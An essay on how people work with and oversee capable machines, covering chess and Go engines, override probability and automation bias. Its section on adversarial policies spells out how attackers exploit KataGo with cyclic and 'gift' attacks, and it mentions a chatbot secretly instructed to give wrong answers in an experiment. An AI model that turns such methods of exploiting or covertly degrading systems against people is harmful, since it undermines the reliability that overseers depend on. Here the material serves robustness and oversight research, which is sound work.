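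Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 Freestyle Chess Tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, ordinary club standard, and reports that they used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Since they can't have understood chess better than the grandmasters, their advantage was probably skill in running several engines, comparing the answers and deciding which lines deserved more computing time. The result shows that such a team could win, but luck can decide a single tournament, so it doesn't show that theirs was the best team in the field.

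The advantage did not last long in fast games. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* describes the sixth event in the series, held in 2007. The engine Rybka, running on 32 processors without human help, came first in qualifying, and only a few experienced human players advanced.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis, compared the quality of moves instead of results. It used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. The comparison is biased against the freestyle teams, because a good human idea that Stockfish undervalued would have counted as a mistake.

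Human help remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains what the human contributed. In one game, a published opening book and the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame would still be a draw, because the opponent could block the dark squares and stop the extra pawn from ever advancing. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won. The engines could not calculate far enough ahead to detect the difference.

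In the world final, Edwards tried something similar against Osipov. He planned to manoeuvre until Osipov had pushed a particular pawn three squares too far. After dozens of moves the pawn had advanced, but the next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw at that point. The game was drawn. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship, decades earlier, had a margin of 12.

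Edwards blames the new neural-network engines, which had taken over in the two years before he wrote. The results of the next championship support this. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) describes a 17-player final that ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were drawn, and the other ten were wins only because one player, Aleksandr Dronov, had died. Ten people shared the title. The organisers could find only 15 qualified players willing to enter the following final.

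This does not prove that the humans added nothing. Every player in the final had strong engines, and well-played chess usually ends in a draw, so a small human contribution might not have produced a win. To measure that contribution, someone would have to enter unassisted engines in the same event. But if people still had the kind of ideas Edwards once had, at least a few of those 126 games should have had a winner.

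Human help therefore seems to have stopped mattering around 2007 in games that lasted an hour or two, but only around 2022 in games that lasted months. It mattered longest where people had time to find what the engines of the day missed.

### How professionals study and play with engines

Ordinary tournament rules forbid players from consulting engines during a game. Professionals therefore use them beforehand to prepare openings and afterwards to find their mistakes. Any engine analysis they use during a game comes from memory.

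Go professionals spend hours a day playing against AI and analysing games with it, according to 羊城晚报, and they have dropped opening patterns used for centuries. Shin Jin-seo reportedly studies with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match AI's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes a dispute among players over whether training to reproduce AI's moves, instead of developing their own style, is making the game less creative.

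In the first game of the July match, Shin Jin-seo had not expected KataGo's second stone, the third move of the game. He said afterwards that all his preparation had become useless within two moves, and that he had wanted to ask to restart the game. He made no serious mistake in the opening but never recovered his composure.

For the second game he switched to a long, well-known opening sequence that quickly filled much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and he avoided complicated fights. Professionals often have good reasons of this kind to pass over the move a program would choose. The program's move may be best only if a string of difficult moves follows it, and a human who can't find them will do better with something simpler. A slightly worse move can also be a good choice against a human opponent who is unlikely to have studied it.

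Engines have changed commentary as well, since spectators no longer need an expert to explain who is ahead. 观察者网 reported that before the deciding game, the program estimated Shin Jin-seo's chance of winning at 99%. But he had lost the first game from the same two-stone start, and said that at one point in the second he thought he was losing. The 99% figure presumably assumes that both sides play as well as the program does, so it doesn't measure the chance that a particular human will win.

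*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 essay by someone who taught at a Go school, describes students who started a normal online game, got stuck on a difficult or annoying move, and checked an AI program's suggestion. Most were curious or lazy rather than determined to cheat.

In the discussion following *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, one reader suggests that students learn little from a program's moves because a good move looks obvious once shown, so they feel they have understood it. But recognising a good move is much easier than finding one, just as checking a proof is easier than writing it. The essayist adds that chess has less of this problem because chess websites detect and punish cheats more readily than Go servers do.

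These are one teacher's observations and some readers' opinions, not measurements. They do fit Jones and colleagues' finding that people without feedback barely distinguished a good chatbot from a bad one.

Players accept engines' judgment of the best move, but they still play each other, and people still prefer to watch humans. According to the same essay, human chess has flourished online, while the yearly computer championship attracts a few hundred viewers.

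### Whether Go players now make better decisions

People who only copied machines might gain little judgment of their own. The largest study of whether people do more than copy is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021.

The researchers used KataGo to score each move. The program first chose its own best move in the same position, then estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. They defined the quality of the human decision as:

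decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 54% chance of winning and the human's gave 51%, the human's score would be 97%.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. They studied only the first 60 moves of each game, so they subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first departed from all earlier games at move 10 scored 50, and one that departed at move 25 scored 35.

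The quality of Go players' decisions barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The novelty of their moves also jumped, after declining gradually for decades, as one would expect when the stock of known sequences keeps growing.

Novel moves improved the most, by 1.11 percentage points, while other moves improved by 0.60. Before superhuman AI, a game's first novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after the researchers accounted for who played it and when. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse.

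Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so someone who lost 0.6 fewer points per move would be about 18 points better off by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved. That advantage matters less than it seems in games between humans, because KataGo's estimates assume very strong play for the rest of the game, and human players make larger mistakes later on.

Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised AI's moves. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have reached a new position by move 21 and nobody could have memorised what to do there. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred sequence. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before the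 change, so that moves players had copied from those games would no longer count as new. This hardly affected the rise in novelty.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but players may still have learned general habits from AI without fully understanding them. The study also doesn't show whether players improved in the middle and end of the game, where Go games are often decided. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found that players made better moves after AI programs became available, but they examined only 30 moves a game (750,990 moves from 25,033 games), whereas Shin Jin-seo's second game against KataGo lasted 299 moves.

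Some strong amateurs doubt that much has changed. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), writing as a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data from Shin and colleagues suggest a minimal effect on human play. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, another writer argues that play has improved only before move 60, while players can still imitate what they have memorised.

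Professionals are more positive. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that Lee Sedol told a conference in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly people improve as they understand AI and learn from it. Lee also compared the difference in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, according to the report. Lee retired years ago, so there would be a gap between them even if nobody had learned anything from AI.

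Professionals almost certainly open games better than they used to, and AI is the most likely reason, because nothing else explains a sudden rise after 66 flat years. It is unclear whether their judgment has improved in unfamiliar positions late in the game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that players seem to improve when they can see a program's reasoning. That would help explain why home analysis programs, which show candidate moves and how good each one is, might teach more than AlphaGo's published games did.

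### Where superhuman Go programs fail

Players who accept that KataGo is far stronger than they are tend to assume its moves are right. 羊城晚报 reports that when a program starts a fight, or ignores a group of its own stones that looks in danger, human experts are almost certain it has already worked out the answer and usually stay away.

A Go program that outplays people can still make serious mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It plays Go badly but wins by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo blunders.

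The researchers trained the attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When choosing a move, the attacker could query KataGo's neural network to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

The most successful trick is called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker places a small group and lets KataGo build a ring of stones around it, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not treat the ring as in danger until it is too late to save it. A human expert can learn the trick and beat the program without a computer's help, and even a novice can learn to defend against it.

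KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the attacker. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

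The repaired programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against, but each time the researchers could train a new attacker that won. The table shows how often new attackers beat the first two kinds of repaired program. KataGo searches more positions before each move when it has more computing time, and it needs to search only about 64 per move to play at a superhuman level.

| Repair | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
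|---|---|---|---|
| Examples added to training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Examples added to training (December 2023 version) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples added (May 2024 version) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

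In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The program had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these programs learn, by playing against copies of themselves. A copy has the same blind spot as the program, so it never exploits that weakness.

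The repairs helped somewhat. Attackers won less often than the original 97%, especially when KataGo searched more, and finding new attacks took effort. The attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat, but that much computing would still take a single graphics processor hundreds of days.

The most recent account is an informal one from the 2026 discussion of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*. One participant said that, as they understood it, developers can fix individual attacks with more training or design changes, but people can still find new ones. The participant had never heard of anyone memorising these attacks to use in real games. Shin Jin-seo won without one in July 2026, using a head start and cautious play.

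KataGo is still a strong player, but these results show that its average strength is a poor guide to how it will do in an unusual position. Suppose a dangerous ring appeared by chance once in every 10,000 games and KataGo lost all of those games. It would still have one of the best records in history, and nobody looking at that record would guess that it makes a mistake a novice could be taught to avoid. The record would mostly reflect common positions, so it would be little help in predicting how KataGo would do against an attacker who looks for rare ones.

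### What carries over to overseeing AI

Go and chess players can learn unusually easily how far to trust a machine. The rules never change, and as Dean points out, the only reward in Go comes at the end, when a player has won or lost. Players who ignore an engine's advice can find out afterwards how much that hurt their chances. By contrast, a lender who overrules an AI system and refuses a loan will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The rapid improvement in professional Go openings depended on clear feedback, so supervisors of AI in most other fields should not expect to learn as quickly.

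Players who doubt one engine can also ask a second, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even in Go. Wang and colleagues found that their attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. If several AI systems learned in similar ways, they may agree only because they share a mistake. The same should be true outside games, where systems from different companies often learn from much the same data.

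Go researchers could measure the quality of human decisions only by comparing them with a superhuman program's evaluations. That is reasonable for ordinary professional games, but it would fail in the cases that matter most for oversight, where the program is wrong. In a cyclic position, where a group of stones forms a ring, KataGo would probably score an amateur's correct move to save the ring as a wasted move. An organisation that scores its human reviewers by how often they agree with an AI system would make the same error and teach them to stop objecting.

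The history of human–engine teams is discouraging if the human's only job is to make decisions more accurate. An override improves a decision only if the person is more likely than the machine to be right in that case. People helped while they could spot things that engines missed, but engines closed those gaps within about 25 years of Deep Blue's win. The rules of chess define winning, whereas a person supervising an AI system that treats patients or spends public money may also have to judge whether it is pursuing the right goal, which better calculation does not settle.

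The cyclic attack suggests that supervisors don't have to match a system's overall ability to catch some of its worst errors. An amateur who could never beat KataGo in a normal game can still see that a ring of stones is about to die. But supervisors need to look at the position and believe what they see, instead of assuming that the machine must have a reason for its move.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should have been an easy game in which to make AI reliable. The programs are far better than humans, an opponent can attack only by making legal moves, and the researchers knew in advance which weakness to fix. AI assistants accept almost any text as input, so an attacker has far more options. A system that has passed tests on its known failures may therefore still have similar failures that nobody has found.

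Tournament rules have also protected human skill in a way that few workplaces do. Go and chess professionals study with engines for hours but have to play without them, so they have a strong reason to understand what they have learned, and they quickly find out when they haven't. Doctors and pilots, whose skills may fade as they rely on automation, seldom face such a regular test. The students who looked up moves during their online games also avoided it.

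## When overriding a machine improves the decision

In chess, human help stopped adding much once engines no longer had the weaknesses that people used to spot. Simple probability shows when the same should happen in other tasks and what could prevent it.

### The basic case

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes/no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The machine is right with probability a and the person with probability h. Their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

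When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. The machine is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). So:

chance that the machine is right when the two disagree = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a person who is right 80% of the time.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements where the machine is right | Disagreements where the person is right | Chance that the machine is right |
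|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 96% |

The machine is more likely to be right in a disagreement exactly when its accuracy, a, exceeds the person's, h, so someone with no other information should side with whichever is more accurate on average. A person who overrode the 99% accurate machine at every disagreement would correct eight errors and create 198.

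Experts who override a machine don't always improve the decision. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists knew that an AI system's probability estimates were well calibrated (findings it rated 90% likely were present about 90% of the time), but many replaced its confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Agarwal's team recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

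Overriding without being able to tell good outputs from bad does even more damage. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a machine that gets seven of ten yes/no decisions right and a person who overrides three of them. Between four and ten decisions will end up right, depending on which three the person overrides, with an average of 5.8 if they pick at random. Too many overrides make improvement impossible. If a machine gets 90 of 100 decisions right, for example, a person who overrides more than 20 must do worse, because at most ten of those overrides can be correct.

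### What can change the answer

A person may have information about a case that the machine lacks, for example that a patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in the records. Suppose that, in disagreements with the 95% machine, such information turns up ten times as often when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The odds were 190 to 40 in the machine's favour, and the new information cuts them to 19 to 40. The machine then has a 32% chance of being right, so the person should override it.

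People can also improve on a more accurate machine if they know when their own judgment is reliable. Suppose the person with 80% accuracy is right on 99% of familiar cases and 61% of unfamiliar ones, that the two kinds are equally common, and that the machine is right on 95% of both. By keeping their own answer on familiar cases and following the machine on the rest, the person reaches 97% accuracy, higher than either alone. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of case apart can do no better than always following the machine.

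An AI's confidence can also help a person decide when to override it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a person should switch to the AI's answer when its confidence is above the level at which it is as accurate as they are. This works only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right.

Concern about appearances can make people too quick to override a machine. In a model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who are penalised for visibly relying on AI reject some advice they believe is better than their own answer. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and a worker considers the penalty as bad as losing ten percentage points of accuracy. A worker who is 90% sure of their own answer will then override the machine.

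Shared errors make a human check less useful. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure them with the correlation ρ between the person's errors and the machine's, which is 0 when the errors are independent:

chance that both are wrong = (1 − h)(1 − a) + ρ√[h(1 − h)a(1 − a)]

If the errors of the 80% person and the 95% machine have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks, both are wrong in 36 cases out of 1,000 instead of ten. The person is right on only 14 of the machine's 50 errors instead of 40, and the machine is right in 92% of disagreements instead of 83%. Agreement is also less reassuring, since an answer they agree on is wrong 4.4% of the time instead of 1.3%.

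### When some mistakes cost more than others

Missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. If p is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of wrongly accepting. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of wrongly overriding. Overriding is cheaper when:

p > cost of wrongly overriding / (cost of wrongly overriding + cost of wrongly accepting)

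If wrongly accepting a machine's answer does 100 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, a person should override once the chance of machine error passes 1/101, or about 1%. This reverses the advice about the 99% accurate machine. When that machine disagrees with the 80% accurate person, it is wrong about 4% of the time, so the person should override it even though 96% of those overrides will be mistaken. Over 1,000 cases, overriding at every disagreement would do 198 units of harm through 198 needless overrides, while accepting the machine's answer each time would do 800 units through eight errors.

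Finding errors also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures that another AI had extracted from financial statements. The researchers counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts, so it would be worth doing at error rates above about 1.6%. Human reviewers might catch more or fewer errors in the same time.

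### Why rarer errors make review harder

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of a machine's errors and wrongly flags 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Wrong decisions if the reviewer overrides every flagged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
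| 5% | 35 of 50 | 47.5 | 42% | 62.5 |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 49.5 | 12% | 52.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 of 1 | 50 | 1.4% | 50 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but the share of flags that are right falls sharply as the machine makes fewer errors, because there are fewer to find. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer raises about 72 flags for every error they catch. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overriding every flagged output improves accuracy only when the machine is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. If missing an error does 100 times as much harm as a needless override, overriding every flagged output is still just worthwhile at an error rate of 0.1%, because 1.4% of flags are right and only 1% need to be.

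A catch rate of 70% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If reviewers caught 30% of errors and the machine erred 1% of the time, fewer than 6% of their flags would mark real errors.

Catch rates also tend to fall as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. When one case in ten was a target, the average person missed 51% of the targets. People also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer, so a real reviewer might flag fewer correct outputs than the table assumes, but would probably miss more errors.

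### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers measure appropriate reliance in several ways, which can produce very different results for the same reviewer. Suppose a reviewer answers 100 yes/no questions alone, then sees a machine's answers and can revise their own. The reviewer initially gets 80 right, the machine gets 90 right, and their errors are independent.

| Reviewer's first answer | Machine's answer | Cases | What the reviewer does | Final answers that are right |
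|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Keeps the answer | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Switches in 9 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Switches in 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

The older measures include every case. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, here four out of ten (40%). Under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here nine out of 90 (10%).

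Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this mixes up persuasion and coincidence. In two of the four cases of "over-reliance", the reviewer had already made the same mistake alone. Their own measures count only cases where the person and the machine initially disagree:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

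relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

The reviewer's RAIR is 9/18, or 50%, and their RSR is 6/8, or 75%. They rejected half of the corrections they needed, which the under-reliance score of 10% does not make clear. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues', and two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

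A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) connects these measures to accuracy:

final accuracy = ha + (1 − h)a × RAIR + h(1 − a) × RSR

The reviewer ends up with 87% accuracy, better than their own 80% but worse than the machine's 90%. With the same RSR, they would need a RAIR above 67% to beat the machine. If the machine were 99% accurate, even a reviewer who never abandoned a right answer would need a RAIR above 96% to beat it.

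It is hard to raise RAIR and RSR together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. Schemmer and colleagues had more success when they asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's classification raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants' final accuracy was not significantly better than their accuracy without advice.

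People can also score better overall without getting better at catching a machine's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition treats close calls and obvious mistakes alike. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If the 100 questions contained enough information to show who was right in every disagreement, an ideal reviewer would score 98. The actual reviewer followed the machine in 11 of the 26 disagreements and scored 87, but would have scored 91 by choosing the best 11. Of the 11 points lost, seven came from following the machine too rarely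 and four from following it in the wrong cases. Telling the reviewer how accurate the machine is might reduce the seven-point loss but would do little about the other four.

### When human–AI teams beat the better of the two

The largest reviews find that people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured the difference in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, with positive numbers meaning the team did better. The average was 0.64 compared with humans alone and −0.23 compared with the better of the two.

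On average, human-AI teams did better than the stronger partner working alone when that partner was the human (effect size 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (−0.54). One research group tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

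Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) extended the work to generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. The average effect of combining humans and AI was 0.53 compared with humans alone and −0.35 compared with the better of human or AI alone, or −0.20 without outliers. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, which is slightly biased against teams because luck helps determine which partner scores better alone.

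Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The pattern makes sense given the formulas, because a person who does the part they are better at doesn't have to decide which of the machine's answers to reject.

People might also learn when to override if they found out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten gave people this feedback. When people received explanations from the AI, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 0.30 is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback.

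In another approach, described in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie, so nobody is asked to judge advice. If all errors are independent, two people who are each 80% accurate and a machine that is 90% accurate reach 93% together. But the machine does better alone once its accuracy passes 94%.

### Overriding an output and stopping a system

All these formulas treat one output at a time and assume that the machine's accuracy is known and stable. The power to stop or correct a system is most valuable when that assumption fails. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate, and a faulty update raises the rate to 30%. Reviewers who kept deferring, as was sensible before the update, would let through about 300 errors a day. They could override the errors they noticed, but restoring the old version would bring the total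 back to about 10 a day.

How much that power is worth depends on how likely such a failure is, how much harm it would do each day and how quickly someone would notice. The formulas include none of these factors, and a machine's accuracy before the update wouldn't reveal them either.

Judging accuracy also requires agreement about what counts as a right answer. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may need to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because an AI system's aims don't match human values. A lender's system could predict defaults perfectly while excluding people the law protects, and overriding a few of its decisions would not fix the rule that produced them. A hospital or bank can reasonably tell its staff to accept nearly all of a system's outputs and still insist on being able to switch it off.

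## Why people stop checking automated advice

Reviewers can become worse at catching errors as they get used to a system, for several reasons that reinforce each other. The formulas for deciding when to override a machine treat this ability as fixed.

An insurance assessor reviewing an AI system's decisions on claims might find nearly all of them right for weeks. Careful reading rarely turns up an error, so the assessor's attention moves to other work. Approving a decision takes one click, while checking it means opening the file. The assessor sees the system's answer before opening the file, and then tends to notice evidence that fits it. After a year of deciding hardly any claims from scratch, the assessor has become worse at it. If a decision turns out badly, the system seems at least partly to blame.

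Most studies test only one part of this process. The evidence that people follow wrong advice is much stronger than the evidence that they lose their skills.

### Missed problems and wrong recommendations

Psychologists first studied the problem in settings such as cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

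Students with the computer made two kinds of error. In errors of omission, they missed a problem because the computer had not mentioned it, and on this monitoring task they did worse than students who had no computer. In errors of commission, they did what the computer recommended even though the instruments contradicted it. Errors of omission are harder to avoid because people have to keep looking for problems when nothing prompts them to, whereas someone about to make an error of commission has a recommendation to question.

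In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed. They linked complacency to competition for attention, since people mainly monitored a machine poorly when they were also doing other tasks. Complacency affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

With chatbots, people may start checking less carefully without first seeing a long period of good service. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed questions with an adviser that was either a chatbot or another person. The instructions didn't say which, but 94% of those who had the chatbot recognised it as an AI. In the first conversation where the adviser disagreed with them, before either adviser had a track record, 83% of those with the chatbot adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those with a person.

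### Effort and the first answer on the screen

Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

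Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The extra work of correcting suggestions made people more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong, which is harmful only if the suggestions they accept are often wrong.

Unwillingness to make an effort was not the only reason participants missed errors. They caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

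A machine's answer can also replace the one a person would have reached alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

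When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI advice and 9.2% with it. In the first experiment, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 36% to 6% when people could consult the AI. In an experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong, but participants may not have known that. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia could reasonably expect them to know the colour of a uniform. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when a normally useful tool fails without warning than that people were foolish to consult it.

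A chatbot's explanations make its answers harder to resist. Jones and colleagues compared conversations with a chatbot to a single message stating which answer was correct. Both ended with a wrong answer to a question that participants had already answered correctly and with great confidence. After a conversation, 42% of participants switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the single message.

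### Chatbots that are right half the time

The best-known recent experiments vary from question to question whether the AI is right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

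In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to about half the puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Although ChatGPT was wrong half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% overall, slightly more than people working alone.

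People who received automated advice were more confident than people working alone, at 77% on average compared with 65%. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident, so their confidence gave them no reason to check it.

Other experiments in the series tested what makes people more or less careful. A 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they told right advice from wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether each answer was right had a larger effect. With both, people rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without. They also followed right advice slightly more often, which means they had become better at judging the advice and not just more suspicious of it.

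Shaw and Nave can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone, paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one. When they reminded people of this before every question, people asked for advice less often, and the share of correct answers among those with AI rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% among people without AI. Small payments therefore help somewhat, but feedback probably accounted for much of the effect in the puzzle experiment.

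Evidence from real jobs relies more on workers' self-reports. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

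The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Workers may also misjudge how critically they think, especially if a chatbot makes them more confident in answers they have not checked.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Professional training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and asked them to give their own ratings on a standard scale. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

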